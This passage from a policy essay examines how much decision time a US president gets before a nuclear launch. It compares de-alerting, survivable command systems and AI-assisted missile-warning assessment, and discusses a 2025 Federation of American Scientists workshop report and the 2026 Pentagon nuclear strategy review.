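De-alerting means making it impossible to launch weapons quickly. Proposals range from a switch that cuts a silo off from outside launch signals to storing every warhead away from its missile. Preparing the weapons for launch again would take hours, days or months, depending on the method. In 1996 the Canberra Commission, an international panel on nuclear disarmament, recommended removing the warheads.

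A short delay before launch would leave the president less time to decide. Suppose a switch adds five minutes between the order and the launch. The last useful order would have to go out at minute 17.5 instead of minute 22.5, leaving the president 10.5 minutes to decide instead of 15.5. The deadline disappears only when the delay is too long for any order given after the briefing to get the missiles away in time, which in the 30-minute budget means more than 15.5 minutes. De-alerting therefore gives the president more time only if it removes the prompt option completely.

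The strongest objections to de-alerting concern the days before an attack. Suppose Russia and the United States each need 24 hours to put their warheads back on their missiles, and one side starts six hours before the other. It will also finish six hours earlier, and during that gap it can attack an enemy whose missiles aren't ready. Each side therefore has a reason to start early in a crisis and to treat the other's preparations as a sign of war. Ford compares this to 1914, when Germany's war plan required it to strike before Russia finished mobilizing. Blair, who favored de-alerting, conceded that a crisis could lead to "breakneck re-alerting."

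Inspections would be of limited help. If each side could easily see the other putting warheads back, both would react faster, and if they couldn't, each might suspect the other of secretly keeping some missiles ready and keep some ready itself. Some methods would also create new targets. Submarines that had to return to port for their warheads would be easy to destroy there, even with conventional weapons.

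Supporters of de-alerting can point to 1991, when Washington and Moscow took thousands of warheads off high alert without starting a race to put them back. Ford replies that most of these weapons were surplus and that both sides kept powerful forces ready to launch. The example suggests that partial de-alerting can be stable when submarines at sea remain ready, but it is little evidence about taking every weapon off alert. If only the silo-based missiles were de-alerted, winning a race to put them back on alert would bring a much smaller advantage, because the other side's submarines could still retaliate.

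Officials have sided with the critics. The Obama administration's 2010 review considered reducing alert levels but kept nearly all the silo-based missiles ready to launch, partly because an enemy might attack before missiles taken off alert could be made ready again. The 2022 review repeated the objection and added that a country could raise its alert level to pressure an opponent.

### Minutes compared with hours

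The table compares the time these changes could give a president in the imagined launch.

| Change | Time gained | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| A machine cuts the assessment from three minutes to one | 2 minutes | Nobody else uses up the time |
| A delayed order that the president can cancel | 5.5 minutes before the order, then a few hours to cancel it | The means of canceling it survive |
| Self-destruct devices | More than 25 minutes after a false alarm becomes obvious | Russia doesn't launch in the meantime |
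| De-alerting | Hours to months | Neither side races to undo it |
| Riding out the attack with a survivable command system | Hours or days | A president or successor can still reach the forces |
| Relying on submarines | Up to months | The same |

Three extra hours would be 90 times as long as two extra minutes. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the extra hours, because the hours after a real attack would be a terrible time to think. Advisers might be dead, communications might be failing, and the president might be under heavy pressure to take revenge. But if the alarm was false, the president would know within half an hour. The major alarms described earlier were all false, so being able to wait for proof may matter more than the extra hours.

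The government doesn't seem to have published a comparison of this kind. In February 2025 the Federation of American Scientists held a one-day unclassified workshop for 30 people from government, universities and research groups. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), found that the assumptions behind adding AI, including its effect on decision time, "remain untested against alternative approaches" that might bring similar benefits with less risk. It recommended comparing AI with changes in doctrine, reorganization and simpler technical upgrades before using it.

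The workshop didn't test any of the alternatives either, and its report summarizes the discussion. Its funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. But the finding is hard to dispute, since the advocates of faster assessment have published no such comparison. Some participants thought gaining time through AI would be worthwhile, but others worried that it could instead encourage leaders to decide faster.

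### Why the deadline has lasted

Advocates of faster assessment can answer that a modest improvement is better than a reform that never happens. Fred Iklé, a senior arms control official, suggested in 1973 that the two superpowers jointly replace their quick-launch missiles with slower weapons. Barack Obama promised during the 2008 campaign to take nuclear weapons off "hair-trigger alert" but kept the existing alert posture once in office. The Council on Foreign Relations says the policy of being ready to launch promptly has been consistent since the Cold War.

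Less controversial reforms have also stalled. In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to set up a joint center for sharing missile-warning data, which might have helped prevent false alarms. In 2009 their successors were still discussing how to set it up, after long delays over matters such as legal liability for American contractors.

New software requires no treaty and leaves the silo-based missiles in place, so it should meet less resistance. But it may be slow to install. The Federation of American Scientists reported that much of the American command system was not modern enough to support AI in operations. Participants also cited outdated equipment and a general reluctance to take risks with nuclear command. Missile warning may be an exception, since the Space Force has already accepted parts of a new ground system.

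The United States is reviewing its nuclear posture again, but officials do not appear to have announced any change to launch under attack in 2025 or 2026. In 2026 the Pentagon decided to conduct a "nuclear strategy review" instead of a formal posture review. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Correll previewed it in August. Liang reports that it will recommend more options for limited nuclear use and that declaratory policy, the public statement of when the country might use nuclear weapons, will stay the same. The review will also inform new guidance for the war plans, and the law requires the government to send Congress a summary 60 days before any changes take effect.

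One reported change could still affect the deadline. Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the review will put less emphasis on damage limitation, the ability to destroy or disable an enemy's nuclear forces before they can do their full damage. Blair argued that long target lists pushed American planners toward prompt launch, because they would lose many of the weapons assigned to those targets if they waited. If the review led to shorter lists, a president could accept losing more silo-based missiles and would have less reason to hurry.

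Colby has also warned that a regional nuclear war is a greater danger than a surprise mass strike, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026). This might weaken the case for keeping the prompt option, which matters most in a surprise mass strike. Defenders of the posture would reply that such a strike is unlikely partly because the United States keeps that option.

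The government could also do both, since Ford's proposal leaves the silo-based missiles ready to launch and is therefore compatible with faster software. The two might compete for money, and a warning system that made prompt launch look more manageable could weaken the case for protecting the command posts. But faster warning would still help a president who planned to wait. Two extra minutes could help the president leave Washington and more bombers take off, which would make it safer to delay the decision.
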